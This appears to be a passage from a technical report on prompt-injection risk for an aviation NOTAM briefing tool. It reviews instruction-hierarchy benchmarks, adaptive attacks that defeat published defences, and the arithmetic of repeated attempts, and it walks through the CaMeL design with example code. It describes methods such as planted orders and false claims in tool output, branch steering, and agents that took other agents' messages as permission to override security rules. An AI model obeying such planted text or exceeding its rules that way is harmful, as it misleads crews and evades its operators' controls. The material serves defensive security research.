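On the user track, the average score rose by 15 points under a firmer rule (level 2), then fell by 8 under the strictest version (level 3). Level 3 also required models to refuse in a set phrase, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that they broke the original rule more often. A model that avoided the forbidden word but refused in its own phrasing would pass at level 2 and fail at level 3. DeepSeek V3.1 may have lost most of its 47 points in this way, but the published scores don't separate the two kinds of failure. If other software relies on a fixed phrase to recognise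 a refusal, the operator needs to test that phrase separately from the rule.

Warnings about tool output helped steadily on average, but their effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite started within a point of each other, but with the detailed warning, Grok resisted almost nine in ten planted instructions, while Nova still followed about two in three. Grok may already have been able to identify the tool as the source of the instruction and lacked only a reason to disregard it, as seemed to be the case for Claude Opus 5.5 with the Atlanta notice. McCauley and colleagues did not test this explanation, so an operator has to test the intended model with the intended wording.

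The warning also made results depend less on how the planted text was presented. The gap between the easiest and hardest forms of presentation was 14.8 points without the warning and 7.9 points with the detailed version of it.

Two of the training studies found that changes to the prompt had limited benefits. Guo and colleagues tried repeating the operator's instruction after the user's text, explaining the ranking in the system prompt, and adding several checks by a second model. Most of these measures helped the original GPT-5-Mini. After hierarchy training, they added little robustness and caused a larger loss of ability, and some made the model less robust. Yang and colleagues found that a stronger system prompt helped small models recover after a user had contradicted it once, but did not work reliably when the user repeated the conflicting instruction in the next turn. A dispatcher's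 conversation with a briefing tool may well run to many turns, but IH-Benchmark has only one user turn per scenario.

### Unauthorised actions and false reports

In this benchmark, the category scores on the tool track come closest to measuring how models handle a poisoned notice. On average, models resisted 77.7 per cent of instructions to take an action the user had not authorised and 80.3 per cent of instructions to disclose information, but only 66.7 per cent of instructions to report a source inaccurately or incompletely. The gap is wider between individual families. Models resisted 94.0 per cent of the time when planted text told a support agent to close other customers' tickets, but only 45.4 per cent of the time when it told them to misrepresent what the tool had returned.

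GLM 5 did much better at refusing unauthorised actions (91.8 per cent) than at accurate reporting (56.8 per cent). Kimi K2.5 showed a similar gap, scoring 85.4 and 46.1, but Grok 4.20 did better at accurate reporting (75.8) than at refusing unauthorised actions (46.2). The leading models had little or no gap. GPT-5.4 scored 99.6 for refusing unauthorised actions and 98.0 for accurate reporting, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 on both.

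Developers probably have more reason to train models against actions that obviously cause harm, such as running a stranger's command or buying something without permission, than against following an instruction to alter a summary, which seems minor by comparison. McCauley and colleagues tried to use requests that would be harmless in another setting, but they can't rule out that some resembled behaviour that a company had already trained its model to avoid. Models were least resistant to the most trivial category, instructions to change the language or format of the answer, which they resisted only 49.8 per cent of the time.

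Failures rank differently in seriousness for a briefing tool, because the main danger is that it misreports a notice. Many security tests of agents count only unauthorised actions, so they could give such a tool a good score and miss this fault.

Even the scores for accurate reporting probably overstate how accurately the models report, because the planted text in this benchmark orders the model to misreport, and a model can reject that text simply because it is an order in a tool's output. Brooker's plausible claims contained no orders, and without a rule about Item E, some of them misled Claude Opus 5.5, although its predecessors from the 4.5 and 4.6 series had perfect scores on the tool track. Nobody has published results for the same model on both tests, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the distinction between obeying an order and believing a falsehood.

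### Older and harder tests

An earlier study, *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025; published at the AAAI conference in 2026), found much worse results. It tested six models from 2024 on harmless formatting conflicts, such as a system prompt that required at least ten sentences and a user who wanted fewer than five. The researchers combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict and put each side in the system prompt in turn, for a total of 1,200 cases. Given one instruction alone, the models followed it 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When instructions conflicted, their average rate of following the system prompt ranged from 9.6 per cent (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8 per cent (GPT-4o mini).

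Models' preferences often outweighed the ranking of the instructions. When not told which instruction took priority, all six models favoured lower-case text over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five. They rarely mentioned the conflict. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20 per cent of cases, but in those cases it still followed the user more often than the system prompt. When the two GPT-4o models mentioned a conflict, they almost never followed the user, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's hierarchy training.

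All six models are now long out of date, but age explains only part of the difference from IH-Benchmark. GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, averaged 40.8 per cent in *Control Illusion* and 85.7 per cent on the user track of IH-Benchmark. The format conflicts in *Control Illusion* are harder to score well on, because a compromise between the two instructions counts as following neither, and a refusal can't satisfy a demand for ten sentences. Many of IH-Benchmark's rules are prohibitions, which a model can satisfy by declining. Any single figure for how often models obey the system prompt therefore depends heavily on the type of rule.

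Geng and colleagues also told the models that they must always follow the system prompt's constraint. This raised GPT-4o's score on the simple tasks from 47.0 to 63.8 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 20.3 to 32.6, but barely changed Qwen's. Emphasis alone leaves the model to identify which instructions conflict. Labelling the two constraints and specifying which should take precedence worked far better, raising Llama 3.1 70B's score from 14.2 to 75.8 per cent and Qwen's from 10.1 to 38.7. In the NOTAM results, too, the effective rule named the field that should take precedence.

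Another weakness of the usual hierarchy for aviation is that it ranks whole messages. The Q line and Item E of a notice arrive together, so a model that ranks text only by its source gives both the same rank. Messages between AI agents are another difficult case. In 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's account, cited by Chen and colleagues, some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

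Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested whether models can handle finer rankings. In their 853 tasks, individual instructions are tagged with priority numbers, and a note at the start explains that the lower number wins. In about half the tasks, the model writes a short program under 12 style instructions, such as whether to indent with tabs or spaces, ranked on up to 12 priority levels. The conflicts are open, and nobody is trying to deceive the model.

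The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2. These figures sound worse than they are, because a task counts as passed only if the model follows every winning instruction and, in the programming tasks, the program also works. The programming tasks have six winning instructions on average. If a model followed each one 92 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would follow all six in

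0.92^6 ≈ 0.61

or 61 per cent of tasks. That is about what GPT-5.4 achieved on the programming tasks at its highest reasoning effort.

Models have difficulty with the ranking itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions fixed and increased the number of priority levels from 6, with no conflicts, to 12, with up to 11 conflicts. Every model they compared scored 7 to 24 points lower. Small changes in notation also affected the results. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points on the programming tasks when the tags used a different style and higher numbers took priority instead of lower ones. For five of the six models tested, altering the numbers slightly without changing their order reversed the result on at least 8 per cent of tasks.

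Training may improve how well models rank conflicting instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method for five levels of instructions that treats violations of higher levels as more serious. Until commercial models use such methods, an operator would do better to write one clear rule about two named fields than to rank every part of a briefing.

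Gemini 3.1 Pro's results support that advice. It failed more than half of the many-tier tasks but resisted all the plausible claims when given Brooker's single rule. It is also one of the few models tested in both the hierarchy studies and the NOTAM experiment. The hierarchy studies do not cover Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which have superseded the Claude Opus 4 models and GPT-5.4. For those newer models, the NOTAM experiment is more direct evidence about a briefing tool than any score on an older general test.

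## What happens when attackers adapt to a defence

Most of the tests described so far used a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker can look at how the system responded, change the wording, try again and keep whatever works. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it often gets through defences that block nearly every attack in a fixed set.

### What a fixed list measures

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attack texts measures their average success rate, but an attacker needs only one text that works. Lists also go out of date, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers of defences commonly reuse published attacks that worked on earlier models. One of their measurements suggests that such tests can reveal little. GPT-5 Mini, a small commercial model from 2025, resisted a standard planted order every time, with no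 added defence. When the researchers searched for wordings that suited the model, they succeeded in 75 per cent of cases.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The researchers, who came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities, tested 12 published defences. Most of the original reports gave attack success rates near zero. The defences fall into four groups:

- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt that a program has optimised against harmful requests.
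- Training defences teach the model from examples of attacks. This group contains Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a later version of the SecAlign method described earlier.
- Filters are separate programs that classify text as safe or unsafe. The four tested were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it ignores the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it.

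For each defence, the researchers chose from automated search, reinforcement learning, a mathematical optimisation method and human attackers. They tested eight of the 12 defences in AgentDojo, a simulated office where an agent handles tasks such as messages and travel. The attack is an order planted in a tool's output. The automated search covered 80 cases and could query the target up to 800 times in each. The table shows how often, in per cent, the planted order worked against seven of these defences on two commercial models. "Fixed" means one standard attack text.

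| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

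The search rarely needed its full allowance of queries. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 46 queries against Gemini and 38 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence.

The other defences did no better. The adaptive search raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Attacks succeeded in 98 per cent of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but it failed to detect any of these.

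Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent, which is hard to dismiss. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this, and their search results varied a lot from run to run. Some of these defences may therefore make an attack harder without preventing it.

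The filters also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed, from 74 per cent without a defence to 39 per cent with either Protect AI or PIGuard. Many of the successful attack texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would block even more genuine material.

Brooker's written rule for NOTAMs is also a prompting defence, but it is more specific, and Brooker tested it against false claims instead of orders to act. The AgentDojo results therefore don't transfer directly. They are still a good reason not to assume that the commercial models, which had a clean record under the rule, would do as well against an attacker who revises the text after each failure.

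The severity floor does not have this weakness, because the lookup never reads Item E. In a comparable class of defence, an agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues left this class out because most of their attacks could not have worked against it.

### A contest with more than 500 people

The researchers also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five of the defences. More than 500 people took part, and they beat every challenge. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, but did not know whether a defence was in place.

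Most individual submissions failed. With MELON in place, 1.1 per cent of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and with PromptGuard, 1.3 per cent succeeded against GPT-5 Mini at the same setting. A submission counted as a success only if the agent also finished the user's own task, which is a stricter standard than the automated tests used.

The success rates are a poor guide to which defence is best. About 29 per cent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without Spotlighting, and about 44 per cent succeeded with it. But the contest offered a prize for the shortest successful text, which encouraged people to resubmit trimmed versions of texts that already worked. People also put different amounts of effort into each challenge.

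The contest and the automated search had the same targets in 29 scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69 per cent. Of the three people who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two scored below the search. The participants did better as a group partly because many people worked on each scenario, while the search had one run.

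### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The earlier calculation for an attacker who tries a thousand wordings is one case of a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. With p = 0.01 and n = 100,

P = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

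or about 63 per cent. The attacker reaches even odds after 69 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate an attacker's chance of success. In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without added safeguards. At that rate, the formula makes at least one success in 200 attempts practically certain. The measured figure was 78.6 per cent without added safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

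The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. The formula has to be applied to each scenario separately, with its own p, before averaging the results. Suppose nine in ten attempts succeed in a fifth of scenarios, and none succeed in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 18 per cent, but even a million attempts at each scenario will break only 20 per cent of them. So an operator can't calculate the long-run risk from an average single-attempt rate, and has to measure success after many attempts directly.

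An attacker who studies each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt. The defender can adapt too, by patching the system or blocking the attacker's account, which makes success less likely.

The setting also makes a large difference. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. The two computer-use figures after 200 attempts match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, so they may be based on a small set.

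### Published figures in 2026

The prediction quoted earlier that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), a post about an agent that works in a user's browser. OpenAI wrote that the nature of the problem "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging", and it aimed to make attacks steadily harder and more costly.

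OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the agent, and this attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email misled the agent into sending the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all users.

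Results have improved a good deal since then. Developers now publish many of them in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from different tests, so only those in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Attempts | Attack success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's injection benchmark, four Claude models | 15 | Opus 4.8: 5.5; Fable 5: 2.8; Mythos 5: 2.6; Opus 5: 2.0 |
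| OpenAI's indirect injection tests, three GPT-5.6 models | average per attempt | Sol: 3.77; Terra: 3.32; Luna: 2.94 |
| OpenAI's direct injection tests, GPT-5.6 Sol | average per attempt | about 0.05 |

The Claude figures come from The Decoder's report on Claude Opus 5, a model that Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* describes as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Gray Swan is an outside security firm. The OpenAI figures date from August and appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

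At a success rate of 3.77 per cent per attempt, the formula would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 18 attempts, if every target were equally hard. The gap between Sol's two figures matters for a briefing tool because a poisoned notice is an indirect attack, so the more favourable figure does not apply.

Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The Decoder's headline suggested that the model may have solved injection in browsers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has the more cautious title, and statistics favour the caution. If attacks worked in 2.3 per cent of such scenarios, a run of 129 without a success would still happen one time in twenty:

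(1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05

The scenarios would also have to resemble the ones an attacker chooses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the outside injection benchmark. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Anthropic observed this in a broader test of behaviour that did not use planted text, but an invented exemption in a notice is the same kind of claim.

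The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) indicate that Anthropic tested injection again for Fable 5.2 in November, so the September card is no longer the latest.

Independent work on jailbreaks, like the work on injection, found that attacks succeed more often when they adapt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play worked at most 0.2 per cent of the time, and nearly all the confirmed failures came from attacks that another model had revised after a refusal. When these revised attacks succeeded, they usually did so within the first one or two revisions, so only a very low limit on attempts would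 stop them.

### How many attempts an attacker gets in aviation

A chatbot user is in the best position to adapt an attack, because they see every answer within seconds and can easily try again until the provider notices or limits the account. In a briefing tool, though, the user is normally a pilot or dispatcher who wants the right answer. The more plausible attackers are people who supply the material the tool reads, and most of them get far less feedback.

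Someone who files a flight plan can write free text in the remarks field. The filing system reports whether it accepted the plan, but the filer would not learn how a language model elsewhere interpreted the remark. They could file many plans over time, though each would identify an aircraft and leave a record.

An attacker who writes NOTAMs gets even fewer attempts. Publishing offices check who sent each notice, and every notice has a number and a known originator. Anyone at the airport could see that a notice reopening a closed runway was false, so an attacker might get two or three notices out before somebody withdrew the account's right to publish. Hijacking an account would hide the attacker's name but would not give them more time. The attacker would not normally see an airline's internal briefing, but could subscribe to a public briefing app and read its summary of their notice.

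These limits apply only to live attempts, not to private rehearsal on a model bought from the same provider as the airline's. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unrehearsed text has a 1 per cent chance of misleading the real tool and a rehearsed one has 20 per cent. With three live notices, the chances of at least one success are

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 per cent

1 − 0.80³ ≈ 49 per cent

Authenticated publication limits n, but rehearsal raises p before the publishing office has seen anything.

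Rehearsal works only as well as the attacker's copy matches the real tool. An outsider may not know which model the airline uses, what its system prompt contains, or which other notices will appear in the same briefing. Brooker's crude texts, found by searching against one small open model, had no effect on three of four commercial models. Keeping the defence secret, however, seems to offer limited protection. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON on Llama 3.3 70B in 76 per cent of cases without details of how MELON worked, and in 95 per cent with full details. An airline should therefore keep its system prompt private but not rely on secrecy to protect the tool.

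One notice can also produce many attempts without further work by the attacker. If 100 crews receive a summary of the same poisoned notice, the model reads the planted text 100 times. If each reading had a 1 in 100 chance of producing a false summary, and the readings were independent, the chance that at least one crew got a false summary would again be 63 per cent. In practice the readings share a model and most of their text, so the model would tend to give false summaries to many crews or to none. More readers also means more people who might question the planted text.

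Logs help most against an attacker who has to practise on the live system. A model is most likely to flag failed attempts, so an attacker who needs dozens of tries will probably leave dozens of warnings. These warnings protect the airline only if a person reads them, which is less likely when the model raises many false alarms. Logs don't capture practice done privately, though they can help investigators after an attack.

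### Do the studies give attackers too much?

Developers can fairly reply that real attackers rarely have the access and computing power these studies allow. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the filters' confidence scores and plenty of computing power, and contestants could see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's internal attacker has access to the target's private reasoning, which outsiders never see, and OpenAI says this advantage is deliberate. TechRepublic notes that success rates in such tests are not the probability of a breach in service.

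Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security engineers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and a defence that depends on secrecy then fails all at once. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters can be useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

Both positions seem right for different attackers. A prankster with access to one account will probably send one clumsy text, so the low single-attempt rates apply. An insider who knows the briefing tool, or a government with time and money, comes much closer to the conditions in the studies. Aviation also has to plan for these more capable attackers, because one success at a busy airport may be all they need.

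An airline can partly test how well its own tool resists attackers who adapt by giving skilled testers its system prompt, its defences and several hundred tries. If 300 varied attempts all failed, the airline could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar attempts would succeed. That estimate might not apply to a cleverer attacker, and the airline would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model.

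## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions: the CaMeL design

Nasr and colleagues did not attack agents that fix their plan before reading any outside text. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In CaMeL, the model that plans the actions never reads the outside text, so an attacker can't influence the plan by rewording that text. But the facts in the answer still come from the outside text, which matters for a briefing tool because its purpose is to report facts.

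### How CaMeL works

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed building an assistant from two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. The quarantined model's results go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to tools without seeing their contents.

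Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But an attacker who can write in the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

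CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", closes this gap with an interpreter and a set of policies, both made of ordinary code. It handles a request in four steps, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, summarise:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the data.
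2. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of value to return, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies it and gives a reason.

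In Bob's case, the extracted address is tagged as coming from the meeting notes. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a policy can let the assistant write to known addresses without asking and require the user's approval for any other. The quarantined model has an easier job than the planner, so a smaller and cheaper model may be enough.

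### A dispatcher asks about tomorrow's runways

Suppose that on 8 December 2026 a dispatcher asks which runways at the invented airport XXAB are usable tomorrow. The airport has two, 09/27 and 18/36, and notice A0417/26 closes 09/27 for resurfacing until 11 December. An attacker has added a false report to Item E that the work finished early. From the question and the tool descriptions alone, the privileged model might write this program:

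```
day     = date("2026-12-09")
notices = get_notices("XXAB")
records = [read_notice(n, RunwayRecord) for n in notices]

for runway in get_runways("XXAB"):
    closures = [r for r in records
                if r.runway == runway
                and r.status == "closed"
                and overlaps(r.start, r.end, day)]
    if closures:
        report_closed(runway, day, closures)
    else:
        report_usable(runway, day)
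```

The function `read_notice` uses ordinary code to extract the times from Items B and C, and passes Item E to the quarantined model. That model can return only values of the types listed in the table below. The table's last column shows the record for the poisoned notice.

| Field | Allowed values | Filled in by | Value for A0417/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| runway | 09/27, 18/36 or none | quarantined model | 09/27 |
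| status | open, closed or unclear | quarantined model | open |
| start | date and time | code, from Item B | 7 December, 06:00 |
| end | date and time | code, from Item C | 11 December, 18:00 |
| source | notice number and field | interpreter | A0417/26; Item E for runway and status |

The quarantined model has accepted the false report. The list of closures for 09/27 is therefore empty, and the program calls `report_usable` for a closed runway. Before that call can run, the interpreter applies the airline's policy, under which only a valid cancellation or replacement can reopen a runway:

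```
def check_report_usable(runway, day):
    for n in coded_notices("XXAB"):
        if n.code == "QMRLC" and n.overlaps(day) and not withdrawn(n):
            named = runways_named_in(n.item_e)
            if runway in named or not named:
                return deny("closed by " + n.number)
    return allow()

def withdrawn(n):
    return any(m.type in ("NOTAMC", "NOTAMR")
               and m.refers_to == n.number
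               and m.sender_verified
               for m in coded_notices("XXAB"))
```

The policy finds that A0417/26 is in force and that no later message withdraws it, so it denies the call. The dispatcher sees that 18/36 is usable and that A0417/26 closes 09/27. A genuine cancellation would refer to A0417/26 by number, and `withdrawn` would return true. A replacement that extended the work would also carry the code QMRLC, so the loop would treat it as a separate closure.

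The denial also warns the airline of a problem. The program and the policy conflict here only because the quarantined model's reading of Item E contradicts the code, so either the model made a mistake or somebody tampered with the text. An enforced severity floor corrects a rating without necessarily showing why it was wrong, whereas the denial identifies the notice to investigate.

### What planted text can still change

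An order planted in Item E would achieve very little in this design. The quarantined model has no tools, and its output can only be a runway and a status. With three possible values for each, planted text can select one of nine combinations, which amounts to

log₂(3 × 3) ≈ 3.2 bits

of information. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the same reasoning to argue that a yes-or-no answer extracted from untrusted text is unlikely to carry an attack. That is convincing for orders, because nobody can fit an instruction into one bit. A lie fits easily, though, since the difference between an open runway and a closed one is a single bit.

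Planted text also influenced which branch of the program ran. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. CaMeL guarantees that an agent takes only paths that its program already contains, and calling `report_usable` for 09/27 was one of them. Without the policy, the tool would have given the dispatcher a false answer even though the guarantee held.

The code QMRLC does not include the runway's number, so the policy has to find it elsewhere. If the policy took the number from the quarantined model's record, planted text could change the closed runway from 09/27 to 18/36, and the policy would then allow 09/27. Instead, `runways_named_in` uses a plain pattern search to collect every runway number in the field. An attacker who can add words but not delete any can make more runways look closed, but can't remove 09/27 from the list. However, a genuine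 notice that closes one runway and recommends another would block both.

Like the severity floor, the policy cannot catch a misreading of a notice with the generic condition XX, because the quarantined model's reading of Item E is the only evidence left. If the airline has the staff, it could send every such notice about a runway to a person.

A forged cancellation sent from the airport's hijacked account would get through here too. The tags would correctly record which account sent the message, but they can't show whether it is true.

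The tags can be incomplete. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby, Gordon and Sands, who present a formal model of such agents in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency that runs through a condition. Suppose the program had set `usable = True` and changed it to `False` only when the status was "closed". If planted text kept the status from being read as "closed", `usable` would stay `True` and keep its trusted tag, even though untrusted text had decided its value. A policy that relied on that tag would let the false answer through. The policy above avoids the problem because it checks the coded fields.

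Free text is harder to handle. A dispatcher may want to know why a runway is closed, or whether there is an exception for emergency aircraft, and neither fits in a status field. If the program adds a remark of unlimited length, the attacker can write to the crew again, and the result is relay as Brooker defines it. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a response written at a security company, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not what a person reads. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. They note that a stricter policy could prevent this by requiring every argument of a tool call to come from a trusted source. Under that policy, however, a briefing tool could not pass on remarks from Item E.

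An airline could accept that limit, but it would then lose genuine exceptions. Alternatively, it could print Item E word for word under the coded status and label it as unverified, so that the crew sees who wrote it and what it contradicts. This seems better for closures, although the crew would have to do some of the reading that the tool was meant to save them.

Formal proofs don't remove this difficulty. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to analyse 25 small agents. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never follows instructions in untrusted content. An agent is secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the reference agent would not. When two models are separated as in CaMeL, an injection can only corrupt an answer. That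 matters for secrets, because a corrupted answer may leak private data. But NOTAMs are public, and a tool that leaks nothing can still report a closed runway as open.

### Security, completed tasks and cost

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, the simulated office described earlier, with their own runs of an undefended agent. Both systems used GPT-4o.

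| Per cent | Undefended | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7 | 0 |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0 | 53.6 |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 50.0 | 54.5 |

CaMeL scored almost 30 points lower when there were no attacks and slightly higher when there were. The median task also needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The comparison is rough because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results and relied on the published ones.

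*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate run of CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. Some of that loss may come from the adapter.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models without any policies, so their results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. They changed AgentDojo so that one agent delegates parts of the user's request to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time on GPT-4.1, 24.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. With CaMeL on every agent, the rates fell to 0.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 per cent for Gemini, and no attack succeeded on the other models.

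In all the remaining successful attacks, one agent copied text from an outside source into its instructions to another agent, whose privileged model then treated that text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, after which no attack succeeded on any model. An airline that connected a briefing agent to a flight-planning agent would need the same separation, even if each agent had passed its own tests.

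CaMeL lowers task completion even with the strongest models, though by less. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced the completion rate by 21.6 points on average across the five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

For those two models, that trade-off isn't worthwhile if the benchmark's attacks are the only ones to worry about. GPT-5.5 had nothing to gain on them, and Fable 5 gained 1.5 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as general robustness, because a large public competition in 2026 found successful attacks on every leading model it tested. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore depends on attackers who adapt. They can search for wording that works on GPT-5.5, but no wording will get their text into a context they can't access.

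The same consideration applies to a simpler alternative. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model to remove suspicious instructions from each tool result. This also cut the attack success rate to zero, while the agent completed 74.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, but they judged the attacks in such benchmarks to be weak. This kind of filter also looks for instructions, so it can miss a false report that a runway has reopened, because the report contains no instructions.

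### Simpler patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects, and each pattern gives something up to achieve this.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What planted text can still change |
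|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request outside the list, and any summary of the results | Nothing in the choice of action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading | Reacting to what it reads | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | Reading documents side by side | The value for its own document |
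| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values only by name | The planner's view of the content | Any value behind a name |
| Code then execute (CaMeL) | The planner writes a full program | Steps that the program did not foresee | Extracted values, and the choice among existing branches |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that the answer may need | The answer, if the planted text is in a document |

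For a briefing tool that only answers questions about runways, map-reduce offers much of CaMeL's benefit with less overhead. The questions are predictable, so a programmer can write the dispatcher's program once and test it, instead of having a model write a new one for each request. The tool still reads each notice in isolation, so planted text in one notice cannot distort the reading of another. Brooker's models lacked this protection because each prompt contained five notices.

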